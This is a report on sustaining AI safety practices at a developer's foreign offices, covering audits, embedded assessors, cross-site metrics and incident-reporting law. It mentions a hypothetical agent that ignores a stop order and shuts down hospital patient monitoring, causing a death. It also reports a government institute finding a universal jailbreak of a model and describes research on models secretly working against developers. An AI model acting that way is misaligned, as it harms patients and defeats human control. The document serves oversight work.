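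Nobody seems to have measured how long a safety practice lasts at a foreign site after the experts leave. The closest evidence is about ordinary management. *Do Management Interventions Last?* revisited Indian weaving firms nine years after a randomised experiment changed how they were run. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, or about 7% a year if the losses were steady, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. The most common explanations for the losses included managers leaving and directors having too little time.

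The practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, but rarely from one firm to another. IGC's *Management delivers* reports that the changes raised productivity by 17% and that the effect was still present eight years later. These results are fairly encouraging for a company that wants to establish a practice at one foreign site and let it spread to the rest. However, weaving methods change slowly, and managers could see whether production improved, whereas a team that performs its safety tests well may have no visible result to show.

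Two studies suggest that the arrival and departure of expatriate managers, whom a parent company sends to run a business abroad, both affect business performance. Neither study measured safety. *Expatriate Managers* (2024) found 13% productivity growth at Hungarian firms that had expatriate chief executives after a foreign takeover. Bebenroth and Froese, in *Consequences of Expatriate Top Manager Replacement on Foreign Subsidiary Performance*, examined 260 cases in which an expatriate manager left and found that the subsidiary's performance then declined, whether the successor was local or another expatriate. They suspect that departing managers often leave the business in poor condition, though a parent may also replace a manager because trouble has already begun.

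The end of a posting may be risky, so it would be prudent to have the visitor and the successor work together for a few months. Postings also need to be repeated, because trained staff leave. If visiting evaluators train 20 people and a quarter leave each year, only about 8 will remain after three years.

### One organisation at several sites

Bird and colleagues asked managers and senior developers at Microsoft why developing Vista across multiple sites had done so little harm to its quality. Several of the answers concerned how the company was organised.

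No single executive in India or China was in charge of all the engineers there. Engineers in different countries often shared a direct manager, who could introduce them to one another and notice early when their work conflicted. In an AI company, this arrangement would also give a worried tester a manager who is not under pressure from the local office's targets. But a distant manager sees less of what happens in the office and may not notice that a tester has become unusually quiet.

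All the sites used the same build system and the same defect tracker. Developers combined their work in small steps, so conflicts between their changes appeared early. Lucent's separate tools had let each site work quickly at first, but made the pieces hard to put together. For an AI company, a shared record of test runs and incidents would let someone in San Francisco open the same failed attempt as a tester in London, without waiting for a summary.

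Each piece of Vista also had one clear owner from design to maintenance, even when several sites worked on it. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a program file. Clear ownership helps when a fault turns up, because somebody has to respond. It can also make one person the only expert, which is a problem if that person goes on holiday or needs an independent reviewer.

Microsoft's pay scales and benefits were equivalent at all sites, and staff had no reason to fear that the company would close their site if another did better. This may have made them more willing to help distant colleagues and admit mistakes. Staff at Google DeepMind in London may feel less secure, since control of Gemini has moved to California.

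Because of the time difference, people at one site came in early or stayed late for a status call, and the sites took turns each week. Rotation spreads the burden fairly. If London always stays late and San Francisco never does, staff in both places will conclude that San Francisco's time matters more.

Bird and colleagues warn that they have not shown that any of these practices caused the good result. They could not separate the practices' effects because all the sites worked in much the same way, and no version of Vista was built without shared tools for comparison. Motorola's successful project, which they also discuss, used similar practices, the most important of which were using liaisons, giving a site a whole component for its entire life, and planning for time and distance. Two successes with similar practices are promising, but failed projects may have used the same practices and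 attracted less attention.

### A London team trains a model variant

The following design applies these measures to an AI company. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from other kinds of work.

A company in San Francisco has built a general model. A team of 25 in London will train a variant that finds and fixes security flaws in software. The variant could use the same skill to break into computers, so the company will test it on 200 hacking tasks after each of ten training stages. A score of 35% would require extra safeguards.

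| How the company treats it | Safeguards | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by shared infrastructure | No run starts without a named owner and a valid approval. The variant cannot reach the internet. The hacking test starts automatically after each stage. Both offices can see all logs. | A panel with members from every site, for all sites at once |
| Mandatory, but done locally | Someone outside the project reads 40 failed attempts. Testers write down their doubts. Staff report incidents. A person with authority to stop the run is always on call. | The site decides who does the work and how, but not whether to do it |
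| Free to vary | How people discuss results, which extra tests they run, how they divide the work, when they meet | The London team |

The infrastructure enforces the rules that a computer can check. People in London still judge whether a failed attempt looks odd, because no software can. The last row also matters, because a team with some say over its methods is less likely to see the arrangement as an imposition.

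Anyone on the team and any on-call evaluator at either site can stop the run. Restarting it requires both a central reviewer, who must be reachable at all hours, and an evaluator from outside the project who has read the raw results.

The company also has to decide, as Intel did with its furnaces, whether to wait for each test result before starting the next stage. If each of ten training stages takes 20 hours and each test takes 4, the project lasts 240 hours with waiting and 204 without. The infrastructure could let training continue while the latest known score is below 20% and make it wait once the score reaches that level. If the sixth stage were the first to reach 20%, the team would wait three times and finish in 216 hours. The score might still jump from 15% to 40% in one stage, and the next stage would then run for four hours before anyone knew. Engineers could interrupt that run,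 an option Intel did not have once a batch of wafers was in the furnace.

Before the first stage, two experienced evaluators from San Francisco move to London for six months, and two from London move to San Francisco. The London team repeats the hacking test on an older model whose score is already known. It tests the new variant only when the two offices' results agree.

After the fourth stage, the testers find that the variant calls software tools in a way that the standard test does not recognise. They may not rewrite the test themselves, so they submit a proposed change to the cross-site panel. The panel runs the old and new versions on the same older model and approves the new one for this variant. Two months later, a team in Singapore reports the same problem with another model. The panel then treats it as a fault in the standard test and corrects the test at every site, including San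 Francisco.

The London team could avoid the controls by training on computers outside the shared system, so the company would also have to restrict access to the base model. If nobody in London outside the project can understand the failed attempts, someone from another site would have to read them.

Sharing infrastructure also spreads any faults in it to every site. If a tool in the standard test cuts out during some of the tasks, every office will report a score that is too low, and the matching scores will seem to confirm each other. The company should therefore ask one site to build a small second test without the standard software. If each setup had a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, two copies of the same setup would both mislead the company 10% of the time, while two setups with unrelated faults would do so only about 1% of the time.

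## Audits and inspections of foreign sites

A safety practice can fade at a foreign site after the people who introduced it leave. Headquarters can find this out only by checking, and some kinds of checks reveal far more than others.

### What an auditor can see

Paper checks tend to miss ceremonial adoption. Suppose an auditor from San Francisco visits London to check a rule that someone must read 40 failed attempts after every hacking test. The written procedure shows that managers know the rule, and the signed forms show that somebody claims to have followed it, but the site can produce both without anyone reading an attempt.

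Interviews are harder for a site to prepare for. The auditor can choose one of the model's failed test attempts at random and ask the tester who signed for it why the model failed. Interviews work less well if the local manager picks the interviewees or sits in the room. Auditors can also watch a test in progress to see what staff do when something odd happens, but most people are more careful when an auditor is watching.

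Repeating tests is the audit method that depends least on how staff behave during the visit. The auditor runs the same tasks on the same model and compares the scores. If one in 20 of the site's recorded results is wrong, repeating 20 randomly chosen tests gives a 64% chance of catching at least one error, and repeating 60 gives a 95% chance. That much computing time is expensive, which is probably why auditors prefer to review forms.

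### Decay and renewal in drug plants

After comparing matched drug plants in Puerto Rico and on the US mainland, John Gray co-wrote *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012). The paper used records of FDA inspections of drug plants worldwide to examine how well each plant kept to the routines that protect product quality as time passed after an inspection.

Adherence to the routines tended to decline widely, although plants differed significantly in how far they slipped. Inspections halted the decline. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, a visit renewed attention to the routines, but adherence then began to fade again.

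In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explained why routines decay. People get complacent about following steps, so daily practice doesn't reliably make them better at it. Companies also need new features to sell their products, which can distract them from consistency. AI developers feel that pressure at least as strongly as drug companies do.

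The statistical model used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection. This means assuming that each doubling of the gap has the same effect, so that going from three months to six matters as much as going from two years to four. If that is roughly right, much of the slippage happens soon after the inspector leaves. An *Erratum* later corrected one of the model's coefficients from −0.037 to 0.037. This coefficient measures whether time had a different effect on plants whose previous inspection had ended in voluntary action on minor problems. For those plants, each doubling of the gap shifts the model's estimate by about an extra 0.026, in the opposite direction from the one first printed.

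Since 2005 the FDA has used a risk score to choose which plants to inspect. The score rises with a poor inspection history and with the time since the last visit. Plants with poor records may therefore be inspected again sooner, which would make short gaps between inspections look worse than they are and hide some of the decay.

Mergers appeared to speed up decay, which Anand attributed to fear of job losses and disputes over who was in charge. Acquisition by a healthier company seemed to help, perhaps because the buyer brought better quality control. If AI companies are similar, the months after a reorganisation like Google's in August 2026 would be a good time to inspect both sites.

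### Weeks to prepare

In December 2019, the head of the FDA's drug centre told Congress that the agency generally didn't announce routine inspections of American plants but did announce those abroad (Woodcock, 2019, *Securing the U.S. Drug Supply Chain*). At the same hearing, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, said that foreign plants could get up to 12 weeks' notice and that inspectors often relied on translators supplied by the company, which raised doubts about the accuracy of what they heard. A translator paid by the plant could spoil an interview even by softening "we skipped it" to "we did it later".

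Advance notice of inspections is more harmful than it may seem, because compliance decays between them. Suppose staff at a plant follow 95% of required steps just after an inspection, and the figure falls by two percentage points a month. A year later it is 71%, and the average for the year is 83%. An inspector who arrives unannounced then sees 71%, but if the plant has 12 weeks to prepare, the inspector may see 95% and conclude that compliance has not fallen. Advance notice may also have biased the study of decay. Its data cover plants worldwide, so if many of the foreign ones knew when inspectors were coming, decay there was probably worse than the records suggest.

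In 2014, the FDA began inspecting some Indian plants with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in 2019 that the share of inspections ending in the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%, and that the agency dropped the trial in 2015. The increase would be expected if advance notice had let plants hide faults, but inspectors may also have picked more suspicious plants or looked harder once they arrived.

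In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. It said it had found serious deficiencies at foreign firms more than twice as often as at American ones, even though the foreign firms had advance notice of inspections. This appears to conflict with its drug inspection figures for the year to September 2025, which show a higher rate of official action in the US than in India or China. The two sets of figures may cover different products.

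Distance also affects who can inspect. In 2019 the FDA had 188 US-based investigators qualified to inspect drug plants abroad. Most were expected to make three to six foreign visits a year. Another 12 lived abroad and were expected to make 15 each, Woodcock said. A new investigator needed up to two years of training. The agency had also begun inspecting 965 foreign plants that it had never visited before. By late 2019 it had visited 495 of them, 52 had refused, and its investigators could not travel to another 37.

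Unlike the FDA, a parent company doesn't need permission to enter its own foreign subsidiary. It can bring its own translator, and it can read last month's test logs from California without telling anyone in London. An AI company that announces its internal audits weeks ahead gives up the element of surprise, which the FDA would like to have. However, staff who feel spied on may become less willing to volunteer problems. A fair compromise might be to tell everyone that checks happen at random and keep only the dates secret.

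### HSBC's bank in Mexico

HSBC's reviewers found serious faults at a foreign subsidiary over several years, but the faults persisted, according to a July 2012 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

HSBC, which is based in London, bought the Mexican bank Bital in 2002, although the group's head of compliance, David Bagley, had warned colleagues that Bital had no recognisable compliance function. A bank's compliance staff check, among other things, that customers aren't laundering money, which was especially important in Mexico because of the drug cartels.

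The head office in London kept learning of problems. In 2005 it heard that compliance staff in Mexico had made up records of mandatory meetings on money laundering. An auditor who asked only for the minutes would have missed this. In 2007 a compliance officer in London complained that the Mexican committee was going along with managers who wanted to keep customers despite unacceptable risks. Some suspicious accounts stayed open long after the committee had ordered them closed. In 2008 Mexican officials took their concerns to the head of the subsidiary and then to the group's chief executive.

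*HSBC Mexico AML failings*, a journal case study based on the Senate report, highlights that the bank did not investigate high-risk customers properly and that its senior managers repeatedly failed to fix this.

The US affiliate took in about $7 billion in cash from the Mexican bank in 2007 and 2008, and until 2009 it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating for money laundering. London had not passed on what it knew about the Mexican bank. SIFMA's *Senate PSI Discusses US Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering*, a securities industry association's summary of the hearing, quotes Christopher Lok, who had run the banknote business, as saying "we did not perceive the extent of the anti-money-laundering deficiencies". The US affiliate shares the blame, since the US government had been publishing warnings about drug money in Mexico for years.

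Bagley's testimony helps explain why the findings didn't lead to fixes. He told the senators that his job was to advise, escalate and report, and that he lacked the authority and resources to make affiliates follow the group's standards. Compliance officers in Mexico answered to local managers, whose profits depended on the customers in question. Senior executives in London had the power to intervene, but for years they largely left the problems to the subsidiary. HSBC later gave its central compliance department authority over compliance staff throughout the group. In December 2012 it agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion.

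Most of this could happen at an AI company even if nobody committed a crime. Suppose a reviewer from headquarters writes a report saying that a foreign office isn't reading failed test runs. The head of that office agrees and promises to improve, but the next model is due in a month. A year later, another reviewer finds the same problem. Meanwhile, another office relies on those test results, and nobody has told it about either report.

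### The power to correct a fault

Woodcock explained that the FDA can place a foreign plant with serious problems on an import alert, which keeps its drugs out of the US. The agency generally lifts the alert only after inspecting the plant again and finding that it has fixed the problems, rather than relying on the company's own claim.

AI testers often can't take that last step. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a way round them that works for many kinds of request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute was unable to test that version properly. OpenAI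 may well have been right, but the institute was in the best position to judge the repair because it had found the fault.

An AI company could give its internal auditor a power similar to an import alert. An office that left a serious finding open for more than 30 days would lose permission to start new training runs until someone from another site had repeated the check. The rule has to apply to headquarters too. An evaluator from London who finds a fault in San Francisco is in much the same position as Bagley was, but with the added difficulty that the people who need to act are the evaluator's superiors.

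### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Outside auditors may find it easier to be blunt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

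The proposal covers the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Testing a model by itself can mislead, since harm can also come from a model that the company never releases. The researchers define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception. The researchers regard level 1 as the best of current practice, recommend that the most advanced companies adopt level 2 soon, and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

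Auditors would see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and would interview staff. The computing records could be especially useful for a company with several sites, because they should include training runs that nobody submitted for approval and that a list of approved runs would therefore omit.

Brundage and colleagues accept that audit results become outdated, sometimes within days. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. They would alternate deep reviews of slow-changing things, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring and with extra reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident. Opening a research office abroad and moving the people who approve training runs to another country would be sensible triggers to add.

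The executive summary doesn't mention foreign offices. An audit of the whole company should in principle include them, but an auditor with limited time could easily examine only headquarters and assume the other offices work the same way.

AVERI, the auditing organisation where Miles Brundage works, has audited Google DeepMind, the developer most clearly split between two continents. It took no payment for the audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, although it accepts credits to use several companies' models. Few organisations could afford to work this way for long, and Brundage has mentioned pooled industry funding as one alternative.

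METR has also begun to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which confidential details METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something.

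### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for a time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company supervises and controls a model can matter as much to safety as the model itself. For example, a company's monitoring might not cover everywhere it uses the model, and someone who tests only the finished product can't discover that.

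In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to take part in a pilot. The organisations' own announcements and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
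|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring system later | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
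| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks on site from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. The assessors can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

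Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can talk to people OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else gets in touch, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

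Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is a valuable right. But suppose a tester in London mentions that a review happened after the training run had started. If the records are missing, which may be part of the problem, Apollo would have only the tester's word and couldn't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirmed it.

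When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the unredacted findings. This is better than the arrangement at HSBC, where the US affiliate never received what staff in London knew. However, Transluce's published terms set no deadline for responding to findings.

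OpenAI may ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask Apollo to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but a fixed limit would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely.

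OpenAI and its assessors have defined the work by model, training run or safety claim, and none of the tasks in the table involves comparing offices. Transluce will work "onsite at OpenAI", but the site is not specified. If most of the approved contacts are in San Francisco, the assessors could learn almost nothing about the London office, even if they learn a great deal about OpenAI as a whole. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking for approved contacts at every site where people trained, tested or monitored the models.

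Anthropic is planning something similar with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Safety practices have plenty of time to decay after a short pilot assessment ends. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. These measures may still achieve little if nobody has to act on the reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions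 about frontier development.

### Measurements that work across sites

Internal and external auditors need figures that mean the same thing in every office, including headquarters. These four would be fairly easy to collect, but a site could manipulate each of them.

| Measure | What it might reveal | How a site could game it | A partial defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports per 100 staff | An office where people have stopped reporting | File trivial reports, or split one incident into several | People from another site read a sample |
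| Share of gates passed late | Work that began before anyone approved it | Backdate the approval, or describe the start as a trial | Take start times from the computing logs |
| Median age of open audit findings | Faults that everyone knows about and nobody fixes | Close a finding on paper | Recheck some closed findings without notice |
| Blind second reviews | Offices that judge the same evidence differently | Send only easy cases, or tidy the files first | An outsider picks the cases and adds the raw results |

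The first measure depends on which staff are counted. An office with 200 staff, 30 of them researchers, might send in 12 reports a year, all from the researchers. That is 6 reports per 100 staff or 40 per 100 researchers. A manager could choose whichever rate looked better, so the company should fix the definition in advance and count only people who work with models. It should also compare research offices with each other, since engineers who help customers will see different incidents.

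A gate is late if the work it controls started before the approval. If an office was due to hold 40 reviews and approved two runs after they had begun, its late-gate rate is 5%. A review that never took place should also count as late, because otherwise an office could lower its rate by skipping reviews.

In a blind second review, a qualified reviewer elsewhere assesses a file with the office's name and original decision removed. The FDA has a similar process without the blinding, in which specialists at its drug centre review cases where inspectors recommend official action. In 2019 the centre agreed with 73% of such recommendations for foreign plants, up from 50% in 1996, according to Woodcock. Some of the disagreement may be justified, because the specialists also consider what the plant has done since the inspection.

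Simple agreement can flatter reviewers when most files pass. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of the same 100 files and agree on 90 of the decisions. Reviewers who approved 90% of files at random would agree on 82%, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The reviewers agreed nine times out of ten, but their kappa was a mediocre 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

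Two offices can also agree because they miss the same things. To check for this, the company could mix in a few files with a known fault, such as a test tool that stopped working halfway through, and record which reviewers notice the fault. Staff will soon start looking for planted files, but the most obvious way to catch them is to check every file for faults.

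## Who is legally responsible when the work is done in a subsidiary

A late review or a missing incident report can also break the law, and the law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate legal persons. Each signs its own contracts and answers for its own debts, even if one owns every share in the other, so ownership alone does not make a parent liable for what its subsidiary does. English law has followed this principle since *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which the House of Lords held that a bootmaker did not owe the debts of the company that he and his family owned. The US Supreme Court took the same approach in *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant.

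A legal duty on the parent doesn't automatically bind the subsidiary, or vice versa. If a London subsidiary trains a model on its Californian parent's computers and an Irish company in the group sells it, "the developer" in a law could refer to any of the three companies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the stricter duties by booking its sales through a subsidiary. But counting an affiliate's revenue doesn't make the affiliate a developer.

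Splitting a model's training between two companies could create a gap in the law's coverage. If the parent uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and its British subsidiary uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the finished model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is over the threshold. But the law, read literally, defines a frontier developer by the computing power that one person has used, and neither company has used enough to qualify. A court would probably resist this reading, because the act calls for liberal construction. The gap also matters little if the parent has already trained a model over the threshold by itself, as the leading developers probably have.

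The act has no clause about where development happens. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework requires a review before any of the developer's models goes into extensive internal use, and the London office skips that review, the developer has violated its own framework. The developer may also break the law if it makes a materially false statement about how it carries out the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The parent can face legal consequences when a foreign site adopts the framework only ceremonially.

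Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training produces), harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't qualify, since nobody was hurt.

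New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses many of the same definitions but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after an amendment brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The main difference is that developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a conclusion.

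New York's act, according to the State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model trained entirely in London is covered once it is on sale in New York. The act's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which might close the gap in the computing example. California's act has no such definition.

Large developers will also have to give New York the names of three contacts and the addresses of their offices in the state. They won't have to list foreign offices, so a regulator could have a complete file on a developer and still not know that half its testers work abroad.

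### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies whether the provider is in California or Dublin, and wherever its staff trained the model. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a systemic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the usual threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter. Meta has declined to sign the code, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

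The stage of development can affect which rules apply, even though the location doesn't. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An incident during early training in London might therefore be covered by California's rules but not the EU's.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
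| Who has the duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | The same | Providers of models on the EU market, with extra duties usually above 10²⁵ operations |
| How affiliates count | Towards the revenue threshold | Towards the revenue threshold; a "person" can be a group acting together | No revenue threshold; depends on which company is the provider |
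| Does the place of development matter? | No clause on it | Only if the model has no other link to New York | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

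The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 10 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of that annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

### Federal plans to override state law

Congress could override both state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would block certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers.

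Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill by September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict. California and New York can also accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal standard, although New York would still require a copy. A federal law could give foreign offices one American deadline instead of two, but the EU's deadlines would remain.

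### An incident found in London

A Californian developer sells a model in the EU, and a Belgian hospital uses it as an agent to maintain its computers. The agent ignores an instruction to stop and shuts down the system that monitors patients, and a patient dies. At 10:00 on Monday in London, which is 2:00 in the morning in San Francisco, an engineer at the developer's London subsidiary reads the logs and realises what happened. Other hospitals are still using the same agent.

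The table assumes that the developer is also the EU provider, and that every deadline runs from the moment the engineer understood the logs.

| Who must tell whom | Deadline | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The London engineer tells the parent | None | Company rules, if they cover it |
| The developer tells an appropriate authority about the danger to other patients | Tuesday, 10:00 | SB 53 |
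| The developer tells the EU's AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Wednesday | EU code |
| The developer tells New York's new office | Thursday, 10:00, but only from January 2027 and if the model is also used in New York | RAISE Act |
| The developer tells the AI Office about the death | Thursday of the following week | EU code |
| The developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days later, on a Tuesday | SB 53 |
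| The London subsidiary tells the British government | None specific to AI | Other laws might apply, such as those on personal data |
| The developer warns the other hospitals | None in these AI rules | Contracts or product-safety law might require it |
| The developer tells its offices in Dublin and Singapore | None | Company rules, if they cover it |

Kodama and Chen note that after the first report, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

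The first row is the most important because the later reports depend on it. The deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, but the engineer works for a different company. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its staff had a duty to pass on, but it is less clear when they would treat a parent as knowing what a subsidiary's employee knows. The parent might argue that the deadlines began to run only when someone in San Francisco opened the message. The safest policy is to count the deadlines from when anyone in the group understood what had happened.

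On that count, the Wednesday deadline is very tight. If the San Francisco office asks three rounds of questions before deciding whether to report, and each round takes a day, as in the earlier example of a review gate, it won't decide until Thursday. The company could avoid this by letting someone in London or Dublin send the first notice without approval and correct it later. Both state laws expressly allow amended reports.

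The 24-hour rule refers to an authority that is appropriate to the incident and has jurisdiction, without specifying a country. In this case, that is probably an authority in Belgium.

### When evidence can't cross the border

The hospital's logs may contain patients' medical records. EU law restricts sending personal data outside the bloc, and letting someone in California open a file on a server in Belgium can count as sending it. Companies can use approved contracts or certification schemes for regular transfers, but these need to be in place before an incident. Otherwise the London engineer might have to remove names from thousands of lines before the reporting deadline. A first notice to the AI Office can usually describe what the agent did without including any patient data.

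American export rules can block access in the other direction. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 a more drastic order cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Under a similar order, the London engineer might be unable to rerun the agent to find out why it ignored the instruction, even though the London office found the problem. The company should therefore keep a copy of the relevant logs where the investigating team can lawfully read them, and have a qualified person among both the staff the restriction covers and those it doesn't.

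### Protection for people who report

The engineer may also want to report a concern outside the company, for instance if managers in California decide to keep quiet. The engineer's legal protection then depends largely on where they work and which company employs them.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report serious dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

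The act's text has no geographical limit, but Kodama and Chen describe the protection as covering employees based in California. That is probably the safer assumption, because California's courts generally presume that state laws don't apply to events outside the state. The London engineer may also be unprotected because the act restrains a "frontier developer", and the subsidiary that employs the engineer may not be one. The engineer could argue that executives in California decided to retaliate, but it would be unwise to count on winning.

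Federal law has a similar weakness. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies with shares listed in the US. In *Carnero v Boston Scientific* (2006), a US appeals court held that it did not protect an Argentine citizen who had worked for the company's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil and said he had lost his job for reporting false accounts.

British law is more useful to the London engineer. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that it is about a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The wrongdoing can happen anywhere and can break another country's law, so a report that the parent has violated SB 53 may qualify. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent a protected disclosure.

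A worker's legal protection still depends on whom they tell. British workers get protection fairly easily when they tell their employer or a regulator on an official list. The EU's AI Office isn't a British regulator, so a worker who wrote to it would probably have to meet stricter conditions, such as having already told the employer or reasonably fearing that someone would destroy the evidence. A developer that signs the EU code also promises not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned while working for it. The promise isn't limited to staff in Europe, but because it is made to the AI Office, the engineer may not be able to enforce it in court.

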